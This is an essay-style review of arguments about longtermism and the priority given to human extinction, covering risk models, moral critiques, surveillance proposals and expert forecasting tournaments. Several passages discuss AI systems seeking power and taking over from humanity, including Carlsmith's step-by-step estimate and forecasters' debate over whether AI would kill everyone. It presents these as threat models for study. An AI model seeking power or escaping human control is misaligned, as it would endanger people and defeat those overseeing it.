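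Another hope is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes this century at only about 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to take over the Earth would probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars. He accepts that settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but they are millennia away, and the table shows how little a cut in risk is worth if the danger lasts for 50 centuries.

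Many pessimists' main argument would be that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by placing civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument out, saying that the question is too large for his paper. People who expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it safe within this century are assuming something close to the best case in the table. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad disputes a common reason for high estimates of AI risk, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power to a catastrophic degree. His objection is relevant to how high the risk is now, but not to whether it will fall.

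### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That figure assumes humanity could survive another billion years on Earth, so the cut has to apply to the total risk over ten million centuries. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, and for humanity to have even that same chance of lasting so long, the risk must average less than two in a million per century. This is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many pessimists assume, so on their view even this small cut in total risk would require an extraordinary fall in the risk per century.

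But this isn't a mistake if nearly all the risk falls in this century (the "time of perils" hypothesis). Cutting this century's risk by some amount then cuts the total by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's arithmetic is fine. His argument relies heavily on this assumption, which he left out.

Thorstad's next criticism is that cost estimates for reducing one risk ignore the others. Saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if nuclear war or AI would probably destroy it soon afterwards. He recalculates the $250 billion estimate for pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill also used, which comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They had assumed that survivors would go on living on Earth for a million years, and that the spending would reduce the risk in every century. These are the most favourable costs per year of life saved:

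| Estimated risk of biological extinction per century | Original cost | With 20% total risk per century | If the spending also helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Only one of the corrected figures is lower. If total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, the two figures at the bottom right fall to $1,800 and $3,000, which are still far above $100.

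This is strong evidence against the original ranking of pandemic spending over global health, but both estimates assume that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, and nobody knows whether it would. Lifland's assumption, which is about a hundred times more optimistic, would lower the corrected figure from $250 to $2.50.

The remaining mistake is to confuse the number of people who could live in the future with the number who will. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in many rich countries the figure is well below 2. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. MacAskill's estimate for a long future on Earth is more than a million times larger.

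If Geruso and Spears are right, systemic problems rank much closer to extinction in importance. Thorstad cites the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that a war or famine could reduce the number of future people by an amount within a factor of ten or a hundred of the reduction extinction would cause. Policies that raise birth rates could matter more than either.

One objection is that nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years. Groups that have many children might become most of the population, or technology might make parenthood easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and fertility treatment did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population, but even a 1% chance of ten billion people per century for a million years adds a trillion expected lives, far more than the 30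 billion in the main projection. The case for the far future then depends on an outcome that demographers consider unlikely.

### When later events cancel today's effects

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for a wider set of problems. He asks whether our influence on the future fades faster than the future grows. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years.

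After that date, some event may cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere, so that losing humanity no longer made the same difference. Tarsney's key parameter, r, is the chance per year of any such event. He assumes that civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so that the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Leaving aside a distant end date, the expected value of the research is:

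p × ∫ (value of Earth + value per star × number of stars settled by time t) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, and e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by time t. In the notes to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney estimates p by working out what share of humanity's labour over the next 1,000 years $1 million could buy. He gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. Tarsney also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that is five million times higher, and warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

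With the lower figure, the research is better than public health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.34% per century, which is equivalent to one such event every 7,400 years on average. This threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because r applies only after the first 1,000 years. Someone could put today's risk at 20% and still expect it to be under 1% by then.

But the result depends on interstellar settlement. Thorstad points out that settlers would probably develop each new planet before moving on. If that takes 1,000 years and the next star is five light years away, the threshold drops to about 0.145% per century. In Tarsney's case of a civilisation that never leaves Earth, the same inputs give a threshold of only about one in a million per century, and few people would confidently assume a risk that low.

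Uncertainty about r again favours the long future. In the version with space settlement, the value of the research rises with roughly the fourth power of 1/r. If r is one in 100,000 a year, the research is worth about 33,000 times as much as public health. Someone who gave that value of r a probability of only 1%, and thought the research worthless otherwise, should still value it at 330 times as much as public health. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it does so only because of tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits.

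### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny chance of a huge payoff outweigh a near certainty of doing good. Bostrom's largest estimate of the future, for example, is 10⁵² lives. A person who gave that future one chance in 10³⁰ would still count it as 10²² expected lives, a million times as many as in his example of humanity surviving on Earth for a billion years. Almost any scenario could outweigh all other concerns if it involved enough people.

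The best reply is that the relevant probabilities aren't tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. If the chance is, say, 5%, caring how that future goes isn't fanatical.

This answers only half of the objection. A long future may be reasonably likely, but a donor's chance of securing it is still extremely small; Tarsney's figure is one in 50 trillion. Yet ignoring all very small chances is also a problem, because any large risk can be divided into many small ones, and a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole danger.

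Fanaticism is a strong objection to arguments that use 10⁵² lives to make up for negligible odds, but a weak one to the claim that a rich society should spend billions to reduce a risk of several percent.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

Estimating expected value also requires some idea of what our actions will do. The problem of cluelessness is that an action's long-run effects may be far larger than its immediate ones, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or that founder's chief opponent, and has no idea which would be worse.

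The evidence from forecasting isn't encouraging. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance within five years, though it stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no substantial collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so there is hardly any direct evidence of how accurate forecasts are over the timescales that matter here.

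Longtermists reply that preventing extinction is an exception. They argue that we can identify a dangerous pathogen now and act against it without predicting what people will do in the year 5000. We only need to believe that their existence will probably be good. Thorstad answers that experts had overlooked at least three factors that change the value of reducing risk by orders of magnitude, so they have probably overlooked others.

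He is right that this should make anyone less confident in a particular number, but factors that nobody has considered could raise the value as easily as lower it. Cluelessness also affects the alternatives. A bednet saves a child whose descendants will influence the world far into the future, and nobody can foresee that influence either. A person could still reasonably choose bednets because their near-term benefits are well measured.

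### Is extinction special?

Extinction ranks first partly because of the idea that other effects fade over time while extinction is permanent. Some longtermists have questioned this in recent years, and several debated it on the EA Forum in May 2026.

Hutchinson (2026) began the discussion in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She thinks it is extremely hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now. Extinction is the clearest case of lock-in, meaning an event whose effects last extremely long. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and new technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power. She also thinks that AI systems with goals alien to ours are more likely than human tyrants to kill everyone, because people generally find other people useful.

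MacAskill replied in a comment that losing control to AI would usually not be extinction in the relevant sense, because the AI systems would settle space. A civilisation that began on Earth would still have a long future, though perhaps a much worse one. He also expects humans to survive in most of these cases. Keeping them alive would take so little of the solar system's resources that a slight motive, such as scientific curiosity or an earlier promise, would be enough. He thinks that if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

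He therefore estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He added that our inability to foresee consequences lowers the second figure, "but not by enough" to change the comparison.

These numbers alone don't establish which problem should come first, since a "meaningful" change could be much smaller than the loss of everything. A 1% chance of losing the whole value of the future is the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing a fiftieth of it. MacAskill's priorities follow if the typical change is larger than a fiftieth and we can influence it as easily as we can extinction risk. Hutchinson mainly doubts the second condition. Others questioned MacAskill's low figure for extinction. One commenter asked whether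 it allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) and for destructive technologies not yet invented.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) concern how good the future will be if humanity survives. Rafael Ruiz, commenting on Hutchinson's post, explained why they matter by distinguishing "easygoing" from "fussy" moral views. On an easygoing view, a world of happy people with good lives achieves most of the value available, so almost all that matters is whether humanity survives. On a fussy view, even a pleasant future could miss most of that value, for example because people mistreated conscious computer programs or divided the resources of space badly.

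Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. The loss is measured here as a share of the best possible future, and the numbers are invented:

| | Easygoing view | Fussy view |
|---|---|---|
| Value achieved if humanity survives | 95% | 25% |
| Expected loss from extinction (10% × value achieved) | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss from a flawed future (90% × value missed) | 4.5% | 67.5% |

Extinction is the larger problem on the easygoing view, but on the fussy view a disappointing future is 27 times as large a problem as extinction. This comparison covers only importance, in the sense used by 80,000 Hours. Improving a future civilisation's values may be much harder than preventing a pandemic. Hutchinson noted that arguments of this kind had been around since the late 2010s, so they don't explain by themselves why longtermists changed their priorities.

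She also gave reasons based on recent events. AI systems have turned out to understand human instructions fairly well, which makes wholly alien goals less likely. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it to take power, but perhaps too quickly for governments to stop them. It might also let a dictator live forever, removing one of the usual ways tyrannies end.

The strongest objection to treating extinction as special comes from the models of Thorstad and Tarsney. Ben Millwood, another commenter, pointed out that preventing extinction has an enormous long-run effect only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Otherwise we have only delayed it. Most people who expect such a fall appeal to something like space settlement, which would stop any one disaster from reaching everyone. But if settlement protects humanity in that way, it might also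 protect institutions and values, so a tyranny or a rigid social hierarchy could last as long as the species does.

This weakens the reason for ranking inequality low. Most present inequality may still fade, as longtermists have assumed, but extreme inequality of power when humanity becomes safe might not. Still, none of this shows that values are as easy to lock in as survival. Millwood accepted that a person could reasonably think extinction was special, and Hutchinson ended up giving other risks only somewhat more priority than before.

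## The charge of moral overreach

Thorstad, Tarsney and the longtermists they criticise mostly agree that we should estimate how much good each option would do and compare the totals, but they disagree about the estimates. Other critics doubt that such totals should carry so much weight in deciding what we owe to people now alive, or that the people who calculate them should have so much influence. These critics often make several complaints at once, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

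### The claims of people alive now

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the starkest version of the first complaint in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 Current Affairs essay. Torres imagines a donor who could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might live in our part of the universe if humanity settles it. That share is 10 billion people, so it seems a longtermist should leave the billion in poverty. Torres also imagines two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected totals are equal, so anyone who only counts lives would have no reason to prefer either button.

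Torres thinks this reasoning gives wealthy people a "moral excuse" for neglecting poverty and all but the most extreme climate change. Karpf has a similar worry and illustrates it with William Gibson's novels, in which droughts, crop failures and other disasters, together called "the Jackpot", kill 80% of humanity. Technology survives, and the population could recover within a century or two, so Karpf thinks a longtermist would have to treat the Jackpot as a minor event.

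Bostrom's arithmetic supports Karpf. At today's population, the Jackpot would kill 6.4 billion people. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, those deaths are equivalent to a rise in extinction risk of about 0.00006 percentage points. But if we count only people alive today, the Jackpot is four-fifths as bad as extinction. Karpf's example is therefore a serious problem for the version of the ranking that relies on future people, but not for the version Shulman and Thornley recommend to governments.

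Longtermists complain that Torres quotes them selectively. Bostrom did write that a recoverable collapse of civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". But in his next sentence he suggested that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". This corrects the impression that he doesn't care about such a collapse, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, which still ranks preventing an existential catastrophe far higher when money is short. A better reply is that all charity involves choosing whom to help. Someone who campaigns against genocide isn't callous about ordinary murders, and most longtermists want to move only some extra money to existential risks.

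Karpf also rejects the idea that harm matters equally no matter when it happens. MacAskill illustrates this idea with a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path. It seems not to matter whether a child steps on the glass next week or in a hundred years. Karpf answers that over a century many other people could have cleared it away, so responsibility gradually passes from the hiker to society. He would therefore give people less moral weight the further in the future they live.

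This is a good argument for leaving some problems, such as an asteroid due in 500 years, to our descendants. It doesn't work for extinction this century, because nobody would be left to deal with the consequences.

A more exact version of the complaint starts from a view many philosophers hold, that small benefits to a great many people can't add up to something more important than saving one person's life. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of such views. The conflict is clear in Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, on which a $10,000 donation would reduce each person's risk by about one in 10 billion, while the same money spent on bednets would save two or three lives.

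Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of thinking would rule out too much. Whether a British man fought in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other particular person's prospects, yet he may well have had a duty to fight. They say the same of voting and cutting one's carbon emissions. They concede in a footnote that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

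Nobody can identify the children whom bednets save either, but bednets reduce each child's risk of death by much more than one in 10 billion. The objection is therefore strong against an individual donor who gambles on the far future but weak against a large public programme. Shulman and Thornley's package would reduce each American's risk of death over a decade by about 1 in 1,800, which is a real benefit.

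### Injustice and existing institutions

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), thinks the problem is more fundamental than the weight given to future people. Effective altruists usually compare single actions, such as distributing a medicine, by how much well-being each produces. They try to judge this impartially, from what some philosophers call the "point of view of the universe".

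Crary argues that this method can't detect the wrongs that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against. These movements object to institutions that keep exposing particular groups to violence and poverty, and to the absence of reparations. Understanding why that is wrong requires knowing how the institutions arose and whom they serve. She concludes that people who count well-being from no particular standpoint will leave the institutions alone, which also makes their views attractive to donors who have grown rich from those institutions.

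Her main example is climate change. She says that when Ord and MacAskill discuss how to limit it, they consider clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, but hardly mention the deeper social changes she believes are necessary. She also asks why Ord should treat environmental damage as less urgent just because it would probably cause extinction only indirectly, through political instability.

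She is right that a given increase in the chance of extinction is equally bad whether it comes directly from a machine or from a war over water. But Ord's ranking also depends on the size of the risks. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 1 in 10, compared with at most 1 in 100 for climate change as a risk factor. If those guesses are badly wrong, the ranking may be wrong too.

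Some effective altruists reply that their method lets them study social movements and use sociology and political theory. Crary thinks this reply fails because the impartial standpoint itself hides injustice. That seems too strong, since someone who wants to maximise well-being can read the history of slavery and conclude that the abolitionists did more good than any charity of their time. But they can't treat an injustice as bad apart from its effects on anyone's well-being. If injustice is bad in itself, then every version of the ranking leaves out part of what makes it bad, including the version that counts only living people.

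That still doesn't tell us how to weigh injustice against a chance that everyone will die. Crary wants to do away with such calculations rather than correct them, and she accepts that her objection also applies to effective altruists who help the poor. The philosopher Peter Singer has proposed that the movement return to focusing on present suffering. He writes that if this is a turning point in history, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the course of history as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the help will still have done good. Crary rejects this too, because Singer would keep the same method.

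Crary and Torres quote Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation, in which he suggests that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that people in rich countries produce and innovate more, which benefits later generations. Crary sees a racist strain in such thinking.

Beckstead's defenders point out that he regards lives in rich and poor countries as equally valuable in themselves, and that other things aren't equal, since money saves far more lives in poor countries. He was also giving to charities there while he wrote the dissertation. This is a good answer to an attack on his motives. But his argument still ranks living people by how useful they are to the future, and many people who dislike longtermism object to that ranking. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people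 alive today doesn't need this argument.

### Who decides for humanity

A correct argument does not by itself give anyone the right to impose its conclusions. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group with unusual beliefs has too much influence over how the world thinks about its survival. They call these beliefs the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming, or giving way to, enhanced beings.

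They offer some evidence that few people hold this combination. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Researchers on existential risk mostly work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of their work. Even so, a report by the UN Secretary-General has taken up the researchers' ideas, and think tanks pass their advice to the British government.

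Cremer and Kemp think the group's values affect even the definition of the problem. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. A future in which people live in equality for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find absurd.

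Ord's definition is more neutral. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long time deciding what that potential is, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can know what threatens our potential before deciding what it is. They are right about technological stagnation, and about some futures that one person would call a dystopia and another a decent society. Their criticism is weak when applied to extinction, which they agree people with very different values want to avoid. The legitimacy objection is therefore weaker against extinction risk alone than against existential risk as a whole.

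Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill escape them. Greaves and MacAskill try to show that their argument doesn't depend on one moral theory. They say that aversion to risk strengthens it, because the work is to prevent catastrophes. They also argue that it holds even if the future of civilisation will be bad on balance, because some civilisation will exist after an AI takeover and people who expect the worst should still want to improve it.

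Cremer and Kemp answer that many moral theories give us reasons to fear extinction, but that few defenders of these theories have shown that the theories put the distant future first. Theirs is the stronger argument. Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that even a modest discount rate would defeat their own argument, and Heikkinen identifies other views that conflict with it.

Longtermists have a democratic argument of their own. MacAskill, whom Karpf quotes, calls future people "utterly disenfranchised". They can't vote or protest, so a decision that follows the wishes of present voters may be unfair to everyone born later. On this view, protecting the future corrects a bias in democratic politics.

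The bias against future people is real, but they can't choose who speaks for them or dismiss a spokesperson who gets their interests wrong. Researchers who take on that role therefore need more outside scrutiny than an ordinary politician. Voters also have selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe that might kill them, so present and future people share an interest in preventing most of the dangers in question.

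### When the cure is dangerous

Cremer and Kemp's most practical objection is about what they call "response risk", the danger that an attempt to reduce one risk will cause other harm. They borrow the idea from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts responses as a component of risk. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war or other disaster stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

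Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about governments that use a threat to justify emergency powers, a habit they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the basis for a vast surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons and to keep much about them secret. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This correlation is suggestive, but countries with such powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

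Their main example of a dangerous proposal comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. He argues that a ban on physics research would eventually have failed, and that a few people who wanted to destroy cities would have been enough to ruin civilisation.

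His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in at least one of these ways:

- States become able to stop almost every individual from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world becomes able to solve its most serious problems of cooperation, such as arms races.
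- Human motives become much less varied, so that nobody with the power to destroy civilisation wants to.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Both are far short of extinction. His argument therefore doesn't depend on longtermism, and someone who cares only about people alive today could accept it.

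Bostrom then describes what strong preventive policing might look like, in a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they describe this as his "preferred solution". He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs other considerations, among which he lists the risks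 that despots become impossible to overthrow and that a world government falls under the control of a bad ideology. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

But the paper is more than a thought experiment, because it lists policy implications. One is that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention exists. Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody could later switch on. He thinks some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He also tells people with influence over policing or global governance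 to consider that fundamental changes may be the only general protection. A government that wanted to watch everyone could cite these passages and ignore his caveats.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that mass surveillance would work. They say there is little or no evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the armies, states and technology companies most likely to create the worst dangers would also run the system. They would prefer to stop developing some technologies, and give the example of weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam and which a 1976 treaty seems to have largely ended.

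Bostrom supports slowing particular lines of research but thinks a general halt is unrealistic. A worldwide ban would also carry response risk. Weather modification on a useful scale is hard to hide, but enforcing a ban on a dangerous form of biology would require inspectors in thousands of laboratories, and perhaps some of the monitoring that Cremer and Kemp fear.

Response risk is a strong objection to some remedies, but it doesn't show that existential threats should rank lower. Telescopes that look for asteroids and tests that find new pathogens in wastewater hardly threaten anyone's freedom. Longtermists also have more reason than most people to fear the Panopticon, because a tyranny that could never fall would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a surveillance system reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two.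 Even before counting the loss of privacy, it would be worth building only if such a tyranny were less than half as bad as extinction. A careful ranking has to include that calculation, but cost estimates for reducing existential risk usually leave it out.

### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and to separate the science of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of how bad it would be. They also want the field to recruit people with different values and professional backgrounds, survey the public, and submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens before governments adopt them.

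They expect better decisions as well as fairer ones. They cite a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a less diverse group of individually better solvers. They also note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. The evidence on famine and war comes from real events, but it concerns dangers that voters know well, so it is a weaker guide to how an assembly would judge a technology that doesn't yet exist.

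Citizens' assemblies have tried this approach on climate change. Cremer and Kemp report that the assemblies recommended sweeping policy changes and laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. They also report that people often become more concerned and more willing to act when they study a subject together. But an assembly's recommendations are not yet policy, and climate change is an easier test than AI or engineered pathogens because its science is much more settled.

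An assembly might also move the public closer to the longtermists' view. Its members would spend days discussing long-term consequences, and in the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, many more people judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider those consequences. Critics who support democratic control because they expect voters to put inequality first could be disappointed.

A public decision wouldn't settle the philosophical question. Cremer and Kemp say plainly that an unpopular view can be correct. Their proposals are about who may act on such a view, and they are most persuasive when an action would impose risks on everyone. A donor who pays for a pandemic early-warning system doesn't need public consent any more than a donor who pays for bednets does.

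### Breaking ordinary moral rules

The most serious accusation is that people who believe the whole future is at stake could justify almost anything. Torres thinks longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Crary accepts that many longtermists oppose violence but finds few safeguards against it in their reasoning. Cremer and Kemp compare the danger to Stalin's use of the ideas of Marx, who never meant communism to justify a brutal dictatorship.

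Many philosophers believe in side-constraints, which are rules against actions such as torture that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes oblige us to choose something close to the best option, but only where "there are no serious side-constraints". That condition is usually met when someone is choosing a charity or a career, but not when they are considering murder.

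They also ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run. They say no, because constraints against such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

The words "nearly" and "almost" create a difficulty. Suppose the rule against killing an innocent person has an exception only when a million lives are at stake. With 10¹⁶ possible future lives, an action with a one in 10 billion chance of saving them all is worth a million lives in expectation. A guess could then override a rule that seems almost absolute in ordinary life. To avoid this, a longtermist has to make the rule absolute or allow exceptions only when the probabilities are large and well supported. The second option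 seems better, and it fits how most people think about emergencies, but it means giving up simple expected value where the stakes are highest.

Ord gives a more practical warning in *The Precipice* (2020). He tells readers never to act without integrity, however important the cause, because one person who did so could discredit everyone else working on it. This is good advice, but the reason would have less force for someone who was sure of never being caught. It works better when combined with the point that people who convince themselves they must do something terrible to save the world are far more likely to be wrong than right.

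The movement's one large scandal involved the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund had by then committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to another group he advised. MacAskill had encouraged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to earn money to give away. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a critique.

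Such episodes are good reasons to examine how these organisations choose their donors and treat their critics, but they have very little bearing on whether a pandemic could kill everyone or how much a government should spend to prevent it.

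## Expert forecasts of extinction

People who agree about how bad extinction would be can still rank it differently, because they disagree about how likely it is. Ord's *The Precipice*, the source of the best-known estimates, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. These are one author's judgements, and forecasters have since tried to find out whether other well-informed people share them. The *Lancet* Commission described in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) also draws on such forecasts.

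### Estimating something that has never happened

AI has never wiped out a civilisation, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, though they can organise it in different ways.

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger from AI into steps. An EA Forum post lists the odds he gave for the first four by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones come true:

- People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves, at a reasonable cost: 65%.
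- They have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use seek power and cause something like $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. The remaining steps are that AI takes power from all of humanity and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Including their probabilities lowers the figure to 5%.

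This method lets readers see where they disagree with Carlsmith, but small differences compound. Lowering each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points cuts the 14% to 6%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 25%.

Other researchers survey groups. In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one that ran for three rounds in late 2025. Forecasting tournaments also reward participants who do well.

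### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and long-run risk, and 89 superforecasters, who had predicted near-term events with unusual accuracy. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, which eventually mixed the two groups. The institute gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

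The institute could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years, but forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes. For those questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest.

A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. *The Black Death* may not qualify, because its deaths were spread over a longer period, as *The Extinction Tournament* points out. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. These are the median forecasts for 2100, beside Ord's estimates:

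| Threat and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
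| Any cause, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 17% |
| Any cause, all experts | 20% | 6% | 17% |

Ord's column isn't strictly comparable with the others because his estimates run to 2120 and include catastrophes that people survive. MacAskill expects humans to survive most AI takeovers, so someone who agrees with him could accept both Ord's 10% and a much lower chance of extinction.

The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the threats. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. But when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI in their final answers. They seem to have thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that an extra dollar would do more good against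 AI because so few people were working on it. So people can put the chance of extinction from AI at well under 1% and still favour spending more to prevent it.

### Why debate changed so little

The experts and superforecasters argued for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's mind (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Sceptics said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. The more worried participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

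Karger and colleagues think the deadlock is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they don't risk being embarrassed by the results. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both findings fit this explanation, but they don't show that the forecasts were wrong.

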